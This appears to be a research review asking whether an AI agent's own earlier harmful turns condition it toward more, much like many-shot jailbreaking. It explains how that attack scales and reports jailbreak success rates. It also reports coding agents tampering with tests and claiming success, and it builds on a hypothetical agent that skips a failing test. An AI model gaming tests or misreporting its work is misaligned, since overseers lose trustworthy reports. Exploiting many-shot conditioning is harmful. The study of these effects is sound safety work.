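# Accumulated Harmful Turns in Long Contexts as Unintended Many-Shot Conditioning

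## Long transcripts and how earlier turns influence later ones

Many-shot conditioning is a shift in a language model's behaviour caused by many examples of some behaviour in its input. The best-known case is many-shot jailbreaking, an attack in which someone fills the input with invented examples of an assistant behaving badly, and the model then behaves badly too. The same shift could in principle happen without an attacker. In a long chat or automated task, the model's input includes its own earlier outputs. If some of those outputs were harmful, they may have a similar effect to an attacker's invented examples.

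It is hard to test whether harmful turns that accumulate in a long context act as unintended many-shot conditioning, because several different processes would also make a model behave worse late in a long session.

### What the model reads

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model produces probabilities for the next one. Software then picks a token, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can handle at once, input and output combined. At the start of 2023, a window held around 4,000 tokens, about the length of a long essay, according to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024). All four of the latest models in Anthropic's *Models overview* have windows of a million tokens.

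Chat models receive this text as a series of messages, each labeled with a role. The system role carries standing instructions from the developer, the user role carries what the person types, the assistant role carries the model's replies, and a tool role may carry the output of programs the model has called. Models learn to treat these roles differently in post-training, the stage in which developers take a model that can already continue text and train it to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, point out that in training, text under the user or tool role may contain anything, including typos, abuse and dangerous requests, while text under the assistant role usually shows the model following instructions and staying within its limits. A transcript in which the assistant has already broken its rules is therefore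 somewhat unusual compared with the training data, and it isn't obvious how a model will continue it.

The model keeps no memory of a session between calls. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains that the standard interface is stateless, so the developer sends the whole conversation again with each request. This record is the transcript, and each contribution to it, such as a user's message, a model's reply or an action, is a turn.

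Agents work the same way, but with far more turns. An agent is a model that can call tools, such as a program that runs commands on a computer. Bolin (2026) describes the cycle of OpenAI's coding agent in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. The software sends the model a prompt, and the model either answers the user or requests a tool call. If it requests a tool call, the software runs the tool, appends the request and its result to the prompt, and calls the model again, so the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one. An agent may repeat this cycle hundreds of times before it returns control to the user.

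The transcript can also lose content in two ways. When it nears the limit of the context window, the software can compact it by replacing the long list of turns with a shorter one. Some of the model's reasoning may also be removed. Anthropic's *Context windows* describes a scheme in which the reasoning behind a tool call stays in the input while the agent is still working through its tool calls, but the interface strips it once a new user message arrives. The input for a later turn may therefore include the model's earlier actions without the reasoning behind them.

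Earlier text affects a model's later responses through in-context learning, in which examples in the context change the model's behaviour without changing its weights. For instance, a prompt containing pairs of English words and their French translations will lead a model to translate the next English word into French without being asked. Each such example is called a shot. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024), the shots were harmful answers, and a few had no effect while a few hundred reliably jailbroke the model.

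### A test disabled at step 40

Suppose a coding agent is moving a large program to a new library, a task of several hundred steps, and has been told that all tests must pass. At step 40, one test keeps failing. Without being asked to, the agent marks the test as skipped, runs the suite again, sees no failures and reports success. The report is misleading, and the action is a harmful turn, which here means a model turn that breaks the rules or values its developers trained it to follow.

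Real coding agents sometimes tamper with tests. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, cite a developer's complaint that a coding assistant facing failing tests "just casually deleted my test file". Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave agents small programming tasks with a test file they were able to edit but forbidden to touch. Qwen3.7-Plus edited the file in 18 of 120 attempts and in one report called the edit a bug fix.

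At step 41, the model's input ends with its own command from step 40 to skip the test, the tool's report that the suite passed, and its own claim of success. If the next test also fails, the model has one recent example of how the assistant in this transcript deals with failing tests. By step 400, the same text is still there unless compaction has removed it, but 360 more steps have followed and its effect may have faded. Or the agent may have disabled more tests at steps 90 and 210, so that the context at step 400 contains three examples.

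Step 40 also changed the files. The skipped test stays skipped, and a bug it would have caught can cause trouble at step 300. Because the bug is in the code, this would happen even if someone erased step 40 from the transcript, so it isn't evidence of conditioning.

### Three links

The claim that harmful turns accumulate and feed on themselves breaks into three parts, and any one of them could fail.

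1. Entry: harmful turns get into the context without an attacker.
2. Influence: the presence of a harmful turn raises the chance of another, compared with the same transcript containing a harmless turn in its place.
3. Feedback: the turns that result raise the chance further.

The most direct evidence concerns how a first harmful turn enters the context. Zhong and colleagues altered the tests of existing coding benchmarks to contradict the written specification, so an agent can pass only by cheating. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks in one set built from large multi-file projects, and on 2.9% in a comparable set of short, self-contained problems. *SpecGuard* (2026), which presents a method for proving that a task and its tests conflict, likewise treats tampering with tests and hard-coding the expected outputs as common responses to such tasks. Newer models vary widely. On 20 impossible Python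 tasks, Ozer and Nti found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 103 of 120 attempts, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 attempts between them. The researchers designed these tasks to provoke cheating, so the percentages are a poor guide to the base rate, the chance of a harmful turn in ordinary work when the context contains no earlier one. The results do show that some models produce harmful turns without an attacker.

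The evidence on influence begins with something milder than harm. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) reports that models lean too heavily on their own past replies. The study used a model to classify 150 real conversations and found this "context pollution" in roughly 14% of turns; in one case a user moved a story to a new location and the model confused it with an earlier one. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) writes the effect as an inequality. Let $U_t$ be the user's messages up to turn $t$, and $A_{t-1}$ the assistant's earlier replies. Then, on average,

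$$p(\text{correct} \mid U_t, A_{t-1}) < p(\text{correct} \mid U_t).$$

The inequality means that the model would do better if it could not see what it had said before. When it holds, an early misreading of the task stays in the transcript and pulls later answers back towards it. The same may not be true of rule-breaking, which post-training works against in a way it may not work against honest confusion. Rodríguez Salgado (2026) tested this directly for harmful actions in *History Anchors*, by giving models a log of three bad decisions and asking for the next one. The result depended heavily on the model and on one sentence in the instructions.

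A harmful turn can make later ones more likely without producing feedback. Suppose, hypothetically, that the base rate of harmful turns is 0.1% per step and that one at step 40 doubles it to 0.2%. Over the remaining 360 steps, the increase would produce only about a third of an extra harmful turn on average, and most sessions would have no extra harmful turns. If the turn at step 40 instead raised the rate to 1.1%, the same stretch would contain three or four extra harmful turns on average. It would then matter a good deal whether each of those raised the rate again or the effect levelled off after the first.

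### Other reasons for trouble late in a transcript

Misbehaviour that clusters near the end of long sessions fits the conditioning story. It fits at least three others too.

Length alone may weaken safety training. Anthropic uses the term "context rot" for the loss of accuracy and recall as tokens accumulate, and *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites work in which performance fell even when the added text was whitespace. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that random dummy text could get past a model's safeguards in tests with contexts of up to 128,000 tokens. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows, so that ChatGPT might point to a suicide hotline at first and much later give an answer that violates its safeguards.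 Two months later, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in longer conversations that it had chosen for their difficulty.

Researchers can separate the effect of length from the effect of conditioning by changing a transcript's content while keeping its length fixed. For example, they can replace step 40 with an honest repair of the same number of tokens, leave the rest of the transcript alone, and measure how often the agent misbehaves at step 400. If the agent misbehaves just as often, step 40 was not the reason. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, applied this kind of control to arithmetic mistakes and found that length and earlier errors both reduce accuracy.

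A user's messages also accumulate in a long chat, and the user's persistence may instead cause the effects attributed to conditioning. Ozer and Nti measured something close to this with a questionnaire about money that yields a discount rate, which is how strongly a respondent prefers a smaller reward now to a larger one later. A sentence about being under pressure raised the models' discount rate 2.8-fold in a fresh chat and 12.6-fold as a follow-up to questions the model had just answered. They think a model takes a repeated question as a request to answer differently, which seems to me to describe many ordinary chats too.

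A researcher can separate the effect of the user's pressure from that of the model's earlier concessions by keeping the user's messages word for word and replacing those concessions with refusals. If the model still gives way at the end, the user's pressure caused it. The coding agent is a cleaner case because no user speaks between step 1 and step 400, though a tool that reports the same failing test for the tenth time is perhaps also a kind of pressure.

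The remaining alternative explanation is that a single lasting cause produces every bad turn. If the tests contradict the specification, an agent may cheat at steps 40, 90 and 210 for the same reason each time, even if none of these events affects the others. This explanation is the hardest to exclude by observation alone, because it also predicts that sessions with one harmful turn will tend to contain more. Even a cheating rate that climbs during a session doesn't rule it out. When Zhong and colleagues let agents submit repeatedly and see which tests had failed, average cheating on one set of impossible tasks rose from 33% to 38%, but the transcripts were accumulating failed attempts, and every further attempt was also another chance to cheat. Among the three models that cheated in the main experiment of Ozer and Nti, repeated failure and criticism raised the rate from 68% to 86%. In a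 follow-up with seven models, the cause lay in the task and its instructions, since none of the 280 attempts involved cheating once a sentence was added telling the agent that the specification takes priority over a contradictory test.

An experimenter can help separate these explanations by repairing the contradictory test at step 41, leaving the transcript unchanged, and giving the agent further tests that it can pass honestly. Tampering should return to the base rate if a lasting cause produced it, but some should continue if the agent was conditioned by the transcript. The reverse experiment, which keeps the impossible test and erases step 40 from the transcript, is also useful. These explanations can all be true of the same session, so it makes sense to measure how much each contributes.

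### How the accident differs from the attack

The jailbreak results don't carry straight over to the coding agent. Most of the differences between the two situations suggest that accidental conditioning is weaker than a deliberate jailbreak, but not all do.

The most obvious difference is the number of examples. Anil and colleagues used up to 256 shots in their attacks on Claude 2.0, and five shots had no effect on the tasks they tried. The agent at step 41 has only one example in its context, and it would need a long run of misconduct before the attack became reliable.

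Bad examples also make up a much smaller share of the agent's transcript than of an attacker's prompt, which consists almost entirely of them. If each of the agent's steps takes 500 tokens, the transcript holds 200,000 tokens by step 400, and the step that disabled the test accounts for 0.25% of them. The rest is mostly ordinary, honest work, and if examples in context shape behaviour, those steps shape it too.

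The effect of variety among the examples is less clear-cut. Anil and colleagues found that examples only about discrimination did not get the model to help with deception, but examples from a broad mix of other topics did. An agent that has disabled three tests has a narrow record, so one would not expect it to start leaking passwords. But that record closely matches the agent's next opportunity to misbehave, which is another failing test.

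The two cases also differ in who wrote the examples. In the attack, another model, which had not been trained to avoid harm, wrote the answers, and the researchers presented them to the target model as a dialogue. Developers can insert such a history openly, since Anthropic tells them that earlier assistant messages need not come from Claude. The coding agent wrote its own history. Its harmful turn is in its own style, follows from the steps before it, and may include a justification, all of which could make the turn easier to continue. The harmful turn is also evidence about the model. An agent that disabled a test at step 40, with no earlier harmful turns in its transcript, was already disposed to do so in that situation, and a second disabled test at step 41 may reflect that disposition rather than any influence from the first.

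## The power law for many-shot jailbreaking

Anil and colleagues made the standard measurements of how behaviour shifts with the number of harmful examples. They raised that number from one to a few hundred and fitted an equation to the results. The models they tested date from 2023, and the examples came from an attacker. In an appendix, they note that the behaviour of Sydney, the model behind Microsoft's Bing Chat, drifted during long conversations. They warn that such drifts "might also occur naturally" when a model acts as an agent with a goal, though they didn't test this.

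### Three tasks and two measures

After the invented examples, each prompt ended with a question for the model to answer. There were three kinds of task. In the first, the questions were requests for help with something harmful, such as violence, deception, discrimination or trade in illegal goods. The second was a personality test of yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy and narcissism. The third used harmless questions, such as ones about buying a guitar, and the bad behaviour was an insulting reply. The insult task is closest to the coding agent that disables a test, because the request is innocent and the misconduct comes entirely from the model.

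Most of the experiments used Claude 2.0. The personality test also covered GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, though Llama 2's 4,096-token context window limited how many examples would fit.

Anil and colleagues measured the effect in two ways. The more intuitive measure is the rate of harmful responses, where the model answers and a classifier judges whether it refused. For the harmful requests, the classifier was Claude 2.0 with about a dozen hand-labelled examples, and it was right on roughly 98% of 2,000 test cases. The other measure is negative log-likelihood (NLL). The researchers choose a harmful answer in advance and compute the probability that the model would produce exactly that text. The NLL is minus the natural logarithm of this probability, so a lower NLL means the answer is more likely. A probability of 0.5 gives an NLL of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6.

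Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is useful because it shows changes in the probability of a behaviour even when that probability is far too small for the behaviour to appear in sampled answers. It also takes little compute to measure, because a language model processes text from left to right. One pass over a prompt with 100 examples gives 100 measurements: the NLL of the first answer with no example before it, of the second answer after one example, and so on. A transcript of harmful turns would grow in much the same way, but in these prompts the researchers supplied every answer, however unlikely the model was to give it.

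### How often the attack worked

For harmful requests, Anil and colleagues report these rates of harmful responses from Claude 2.0:

| Shots | Violence and hate | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 16 | 0% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
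| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

Even at 205 shots, the model still refused most of the violent requests, so the claim in "Many-shot Jailbreaking" that the attack works consistently at 256 shots is a little generous. But the attack's success rates were still rising at the longest prompts tested on these questions, which ran to nearly 70,000 tokens.

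The other tasks needed fewer examples. Claude 2.0 insulted the user more than half the time after about eight shots, but needed 256 to do so more than 90% of the time. On the personality test, all five models gave the undesirable answer almost every time after around 128 shots.

The study compared models from different developers only on the personality test, which is a weak test of harm because the model only says yes or no to statements about itself. The evidence on harmful requests is better for Claude 2.0 than for the other models. A separate part of the team, using its own code and a public set of harmful requests called HarmBench, got Claude 2.0 to comply with 31% of the requests at 128 shots. The best of the other attacks that HarmBench's creators had tried on that model had a 2% success rate.

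### The equation

On all three tasks, the average NLL of the harmful response followed a power law:

$$\text{NLL}(n) = C\,n^{-\alpha} + K$$

Here $n$ is the number of shots. $C$ sets how unlikely the response is when there are few shots, and if $K$ is zero, $C$ is the NLL after one shot. The exponent $\alpha$ sets how fast the NLL falls as shots are added. $K$ is a floor that the NLL approaches as $n$ grows, so the probability of the response can never exceed $e^{-K}$.

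When $K$ is zero, taking logarithms of both sides gives

$$\log \text{NLL} = \log C - \alpha \log n,$$

which is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. $C$ determines where the line starts and $\alpha$ how steeply it falls, so they are known as the intercept and the slope.

Suppose, for illustration, that $C = 8$, $\alpha = 0.4$ and $K = 0$. The equation then gives:

| Shots | NLL | Probability of the response |
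|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 0.0003 |
| 4 | 4.6 | 0.01 |
| 16 | 2.6 | 0.07 |
| 64 | 1.5 | 0.22 |
| 256 | 0.87 | 0.42 |

Each fourfold increase in the number of examples multiplies the NLL by the same factor, about 0.57. Going from 1 example to 16 multiplies the probability by more than 200, but going from 16 to 256 multiplies it by only about 6. In absolute terms, an extra example raises the probability most at around the eighth, by half a percentage point. By the 256th, the increase is less than a tenth of a point.

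Suppose that safety training doubles $C$ to 16. An attacker then needs $2^{1/0.4}$, or about 5.7, times as many examples to reach the same NLL, so a probability of 0.07 takes 91 examples instead of 16. This makes the attack harder, but a long enough context still overcomes it. Halving the slope instead would hinder the attacker far more. With $C = 8$ and $\alpha = 0.2$, reaching a probability of 0.42 would take 65,536 examples. The training methods that Anil and colleagues tried on Claude 2.0 mainly raised the intercept and left the slope roughly unchanged.

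The equation is undefined at $n = 0$, because $n^{-\alpha}$ grows without limit as $n$ approaches zero. This doesn't matter to an attacker with 200 examples, but it matters for the coding agent, where any accidental accumulation has to begin with the step from no harmful turn to one. The straight line is also a poor guide at small $n$, since the models followed it only after enough shots.

In an appendix, Anil and colleagues offer a "bounded" version that repairs this:

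$$\text{NLL}(n) = C\left(1 + \frac{n}{n_c}\right)^{-\alpha} + K$$

The new constant $n_c$ is roughly the number of examples needed before the curve follows the power law. The curve is nearly flat well below $n_c$ and looks like the original one well above it. If $n_c$ is 8 and the other values stay as before, the first harmful example raises the probability of the response from 0.00034 to 0.00049, an increase of less than half. In the simple version, going from one example to two raises it sevenfold. In an older family of models, the bounded curve fitted the psychopathy questions well even with few examples, though Anil and colleagues concede that this may be only because it has an extra parameter. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (Zhang, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) derives a different curve from a Bayesian model, an S-shaped rise in the probability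 of harm.

The accidental case depends heavily on which curve is right at the low end. The rates for harmful requests barely moved between one shot and eight, which supports a flat start. But on the insult task, eight shots were enough to change most of the replies, so the flat part can be short.

### Why a falling NLL is not a rising rate of harm

It's tempting to read the equation as a forecast of how often a model will misbehave after $n$ bad turns. It isn't one, because the NLL concerns one particular response, word for word. The probability of that response is a product of two things:

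$$P(\text{this response}) = P(\text{harmful answer}) \times P(\text{this wording} \mid \text{harmful answer})$$

Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the NLL can fall for either of two reasons. The model may have become more willing to give a harmful answer, or it may be no more willing than before but have picked up from the examples the typical length, wording and use of numbered lists in such answers.

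The NLL of a long answer depends mostly on its exact wording. Anil and colleagues sum the NLL over every token of the answer, and the NLL axis on their plots for harmful requests runs from about 400 to 560. An NLL of 400 corresponds to a probability of roughly $10^{-174}$, yet at 64 shots Claude 2.0 gave harmful answers to between 14% and 37% of the requests. Both figures can be true because a harmful answer can take a vast number of forms, each with a tiny probability.

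The same figures show that a large rise in willingness to comply can lower NLL only slightly. The rate of harmful answers about deception rose from 0.4% at 1 shot to 37% at 64. An increase of that size in the probability of complying lowers NLL by about 4.5, which would hardly be visible on a scale from 400 to 560. Unless the model started with an astronomically small chance of complying on many of the questions, most of any visible decline must come from the specific wording of the answers becoming more likely.

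The personality test is largely free of this problem because its answers are only yes or no. There is almost no wording to learn, so the NLL follows the rate closely. This makes the power law easiest to interpret on the personality test, which is also the task that involves the least harm.

NLL is an imperfect measure of harmful behaviour in later work too. Ackerman and Panickssery replicated the power law in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and describe NLL as a proxy for harmful behaviour. In *Compromesso! Italian Many-Shot Jailbreaks Undermine the Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), NLL generally fell with more shots in every model tested, but Gemma 2B's share of unsafe answers dropped at 32 shots.

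For accumulated harmful turns, the rate of harmful behavior matters. It makes no difference whether the coding agent disables the next test with the same command as last time or a different one. So we can't use the equation to calculate the chance of another harmful turn from the number already in the transcript.

### Topics, formats and harmless tasks

Some of the study's side experiments are more relevant to accidental conditioning than the main one. When the target was deception, examples of discrimination alone failed, but a broad mix of other topics worked about as well as examples of deception. For other target categories, mismatched examples usually weakened the attack, but the rate of harm still rose with the number of examples.

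The failure of the discrimination examples also shows that, at least for Claude 2.0, the content of the examples contributed to the rising rate of harm. Adding examples always lengthens the prompt in this design, so length alone could in principle have caused the rise. But a long prompt of harmful answers about discrimination had no effect on how the model answered questions about deception.

The HarmBench experiment also suggests that a record of one kind of misbehavior mainly encourages more of that kind. The attack worked better when the examples came from the same category as the final request, especially when there were few examples. A long session in which the agent has cut corners in several ways would be more worrying, because it would start to resemble the diverse prompts whose effect carried over to new topics.

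Anil and colleagues also varied the conversation's format by swapping the user and assistant labels, translating them into another language, or replacing them with "Question" and "Answer". On the insult task, these changes shifted the intercept but barely changed the slope. If anything, they made the attack more effective, possibly because the new formats looked less like the conversations used in safety training. An agent's transcript also looks unlike an ordinary chat because it contains tool calls and program output. The result gives no reason to think that this unusual format would protect the agent. However, the final question in these tests had the same format as the examples, and an agent's transcript may be less uniform.

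The power law also holds for harmless tasks. The team gave the base model for Claude 2.0, before any fine-tuning, growing numbers of examples from six ordinary sets of questions, including trivia and logic puzzles. The NLL of the correct answer fell along the same kind of curve. They take this as some evidence that many-shot jailbreaking relies on the same mechanisms as in-context learning in general. If so, a model with no special weakness could still be influenced by its own harmful turns, through an ability it needs for everyday work.

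### Larger models

Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had steeper slopes on many tasks and tended to need fewer examples to reach a given probability of harm. Anil and colleagues found this worrying because it implies that the attack gets stronger as models improve.

Their own appendix complicates the picture. For an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters, they fitted an equation in both the number of shots $n$ and the number of parameters $N$:

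$$\text{NLL}(n, N) = C_n\left(1 + \frac{n}{n_c}\right)^{-\alpha_n} + C_N\left(1 + \frac{N}{N_c}\right)^{-\alpha_N}$$

The first term depends only on the examples and the second only on the size of the model, so a larger model has a lower floor but the same slope. This formula described the results well on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but failed on the psychopathy questions. The link between size and slope therefore seems to depend on the task, and the study doesn't establish why.

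More recent work finds that size still offers little protection. In *When Context Misleads*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models several worked examples that followed a false scientific rule, then asked a question about the real world. They measured the share of answers that matched the true rule, counting only those that matched either the true rule or the false one. Between the smallest and largest Qwen3 base models they tested (0.6 and 14 billion parameters), scores on a general test of in-context learning rose from 45% to 72%, while the share of true answers fell from 27.6% to 24.1%. The decline is small, but it shows that learning better from examples did not make the larger model better at judging when to ignore them. Rodríguez Salgado saw something similar with harmful histories. Within each family, the larger models were the most sensitive to an instruction to stay consistent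 with the history.

### What newer models do

In tests on newer models, the attack no longer works in every case. These tests mostly report success rates, which aren't enough to determine whether the slope of the power law has changed.

*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya et al., 2025) tested many-shot jailbreaking on OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, reasoning models that work through a problem in writing before they answer. In one set of tests, the models had instructions to solve a mathematics problem and ignore a part of the prompt that contained many examples of wrong answers, such as 42 every time or the correct result plus one. More examples made the attack more successful, as in the 2024 experiments. But for a prompt of any given length, its success fell towards zero as the models spent longer reasoning, even though OpenAI hadn't trained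 them to resist this attack.

With harmful requests, the attack succeeded less than 5% of the time. When the researchers rephrased the same requests in the past tense, it succeeded up to 25% of the time, and longer reasoning initially didn't seem to help. They think this is partly a problem of definition, because it's often unclear whether explaining how people once did something breaks the rules. The mathematics results are clearer, but they concern mistakes that the model can check for itself. An agent deciding whether it may skip a test is perhaps closer to the unclear cases.

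Examples still sway the strongest models of 2026 on factual questions. Of the six that Li and colleagues tested, GPT-5.6 Sol did best, but it followed the true rule in only 55% of the answers they counted. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 14%. The examples seem to have caused much of this, at least in the Qwen3 models, where removing them raised the share of true answers by 30 percentage points on average. Removing the sentence that stated the false rule raised it by 8 points. However, adopting a false rule is different from doing harm, which is what safety training targets.

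### Number and share

Anil and colleagues used only harmful examples in their main experiments. They varied the number of harmful turns but not their share of the transcript, so the study can't show how much a mostly clean transcript would help.

Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, varied the share of harmful examples directly. They showed each model up to 128 examples of an assistant helping with a mix of harmful and ordinary requests, then posed one of 1,404 new harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemma-4-31B generally complied more often as the harmful share rose. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B rarely complied, whatever the mixture.

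Raising the share while keeping the total fixed also raises the number of harmful examples, so Dai and Patel ran a second experiment in which they held the harmful examples at 8, 16 or 32 and added harmless ones. They summarised the results with the equation

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log(N_h + 1) + \beta_2 \log(N_b + 1),$$

where $P$ is the probability that the model complies, $N_h$ is the number of harmful examples and $N_b$ the number of harmless ones. A negative $\beta_2$ means that harmless examples dilute the harmful ones. It came out at −0.20 for Gemma and −0.18 for Llama. For Gemma, this means that 31 harmless examples roughly halve the odds of compliance. For OLMo, $\beta_2$ was indistinguishable from zero, so only the number of harmful examples mattered, and for GPT-OSS-20B it was very slightly positive.

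With 32 examples of each kind, the three susceptible models complied most often when the harmful examples came last, just before the new request. Moving them to the start of the conversation cut the compliance rate by about 35 percentage points in Gemma, 19 in Llama and 13 in OLMo. Putting them in the middle had nearly the same effect as putting them at the start, which suggests that compliance depends on whether any harmful examples are close to the request.

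A test that the coding agent disables at step 40 should therefore have much less influence at step 400 than at step 41, even in a model like OLMo, where harmless turns don't dilute the effect of harmful ones. The harmless examples in these experiments were mostly unrelated to safety, such as general chatbot questions. An agent's harmless turns may include cases where a test failed and the agent honestly fixed the code, and those could counteract the disabled test more strongly than ordinary helpfulness does.

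## Why repeated examples change what a model does next

More than one process could produce the rising curves that Anil and colleagues measured. The model may treat harmful examples as evidence about what kind of assistant is speaking, and continue as that assistant would. It may simply copy the examples. Or the examples may activate an internal trait, such as dishonesty, that affects whatever the model writes afterwards. The coding agent that disabled a test at step 40 would behave differently in each case. Copying might lead it to disable the next failing test in the same way, while a dishonest trait could also lead it to lie about something unrelated.

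### Inference about the speaker

A language model learns from text by many kinds of speaker, and it can predict the next line of a dialogue better if it infers which kind wrote the earlier lines. In the transcript of an agent's session, the main speaker is the assistant. If the assistant has already broken rules, a model that predicts this way will assign a higher probability to further violations. The software samples the assistant's next turn from these probabilities, so the assistant will sometimes break the rules again.

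Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. Suppose there are only two kinds of assistant, a rule-breaking one ($B$) and a well-behaved one ($G$), and that each turn depends only on which kind is speaking. After turns $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the odds that the rule-breaker is speaking are

$$\frac{P(B \mid x_1,\dots,x_n)}{P(G \mid x_1,\dots,x_n)} = \frac{P(B)}{P(G)} \times \frac{P(x_1 \mid B)}{P(x_1 \mid G)} \times \dots \times \frac{P(x_n \mid B)}{P(x_n \mid G)}.$$

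Each turn multiplies the odds by a ratio: how much likelier that turn is from the rule-breaker than from the well-behaved assistant.

Suppose, for illustration, that the odds start at 1 to 10,000 and that a harmful turn is 10 times more likely to come from the rule-breaker. One harmful turn raises the odds to 1 to 1,000, and four make them even. The probability follows an S-shaped curve, rising from 0.1% after one harmful turn to 9% after three, 50% after four and 91% after five.

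Each harmless turn lowers the odds of the rule-breaker only slightly, because the rule-breaker also behaves well most of the time. Suppose each harmless turn is 0.9 times as likely from it. Fifty of them multiply the odds by $0.9^{50}$, or about 1/194, so a session with four harmful turns and fifty harmless ones ends at odds of about 1 to 194. At these values, it takes about 22 harmless turns to cancel one harmful turn.

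Both ratios depend on how often each kind of assistant misbehaves. If the rule-breaker misbehaves on 10% of turns and the well-behaved assistant on 1%, the ratio is 10 for a harmful turn and 0.91 for a harmless one. The rule-breaker's rate also limits the effect, since a model certain that the rule-breaker is speaking will still misbehave on only 10% of turns. In a many-shot jailbreak, every example is harmful, which fits an assistant that always misbehaves, so the limit is much higher. Three disabled tests in 400 steps fit an assistant that occasionally cuts corners, so the limit is lower.

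### The Bayesian scaling law

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, turned this kind of reasoning into a rival to the power law. With two kinds of assistant, their equation for the probability of the behaviour after $n$ examples of it is

$$p(n) = \frac{\rho_B P_B^{\,Kn+1} + \rho_G P_G^{\,Kn+1}}{\rho_B P_B^{\,Kn} + \rho_G P_G^{\,Kn}}.$$

Here $\rho_B$ and $\rho_G$ are the prior probabilities of the two kinds of assistant, and $P_B$ and $P_G$ are the probabilities that each would produce such an example. $K$ is the efficiency of in-context learning. At $K = 1$ each example counts as a full Bayesian update, and at $K = 0.1$ ten examples count as one. The expression is an average of $P_B$ and $P_G$, weighted by the updated probability of each kind of assistant. With the rates above and $K = 1$, the chance of a harmful turn rises from 1% with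 no examples to 5.5% after four and nearly 10% after eight.

Arora and colleagues first tested the Bayesian law on small models that they trained from scratch on artificial text from five random generators. The Bayesian law and the power law did about equally well when fitted to whole curves. When fitted to only the first 5% of each curve, the Bayesian law predicted the rest best, with a typical error of 4.9% of the average value, compared with 6.2% for the power law. But the power law did better in the three largest models when fitted to the first 10%.

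They also fitted the equations to seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models with up to 405 billion parameters, and most of the differences between equations were not statistically significant. The fit depended far more on the task than on the equation. On yes-or-no personality questions, the Bayesian law's error for the largest Llama model was at most 1.5% of the average value. On harmful requests, its error was 35% for the same model and over 100% for Gemma 2B. The power law did no better on either task. For harmful requests, the researchers measured only the probability of the opening words "Here is how", a rough stand-in for a harmful answer. They don't claim to have proven that language models are Bayesian.

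The law's main advantage is that its terms are interpretable, so researchers can use it to examine what safety training changes. Arora and colleagues compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with the instruction-tuned one. The tuned model had a lower prior for harmful behaviour, but enough examples still brought the behaviour back. In the odds calculation, an attacker would need only two more examples to offset training that cuts the prior from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million.

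One study of fine-tuning concludes that it "merely modifies the prior over tasks and not task knowledge", but the study's own fits are less clear. On the psychopathy questions, the probability that each kind of speaker gave to its own answers rose from about 0.6 in the base model to nearly 1 in the tuned one, and the fitted term $K$ fell from 0.15 to 0.06. These terms can partly compensate for each other in a fit, so it's hard to say what really changed. In the small models, light fine-tuning shifted the prior, and enough of it also suppressed the return of the unwanted behaviour. Larger models needed more fine-tuning.

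### Weighing harmful examples against harmless ones

With logarithms, multiplying odds becomes adding up evidence. Zhang and colleagues describe a model as having a harmful mode and a safe one, and write the log-odds of the harmful mode after $k_h$ harmful examples and $k_b$ harmless ones as

$$L = L_0 + \alpha k_h - \beta k_b.$$

$L_0$ is the starting point after safety training, $\alpha$ is the evidence in each harmful example, and $\beta$ is the evidence in each harmless one. In the illustration above, $L_0$ is −9.2, $\alpha$ is 2.3 and $\beta$ is 0.105. The researchers then subtract a correction for redundancy, because two examples of the same kind of harm provide less evidence than two different ones. In their tests, GPT-5.4 answered 26% of harmful requests after eight harmful text examples from a single category, and 42% after eight from eight different categories. By this reasoning,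 three disabled tests would be highly redundant evidence.

To test the idea, they fitted this equation to part of their results:

$$P(\text{harmful answer}) = \sigma(a + b k_h + c r + d\epsilon + e m)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns log-odds into a probability, $r$ is the share of harmful examples, $\epsilon$ is how strongly the researchers altered the inputs to defeat safeguards, and $m$ is the number of harm categories. The fitted equation predicted the success rates in the remaining results with an average error of 3.1 percentage points and a root-mean-square error of 3.5.

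The fit is good, but it only loosely supports the derivation. The fitted equation has a separate term for the share of harmful examples, while in the derivation the share matters only through the two counts. The derivation also gives every harmful example the same weight apart from redundancy. GPT-5.4 gave harmful answers 11% of the time with no text examples, 29% with four, 36% with eight and 47% with twelve. The first four examples multiplied the odds of a harmful answer by 3.4, the next four by 1.3 and the last four by 1.6.

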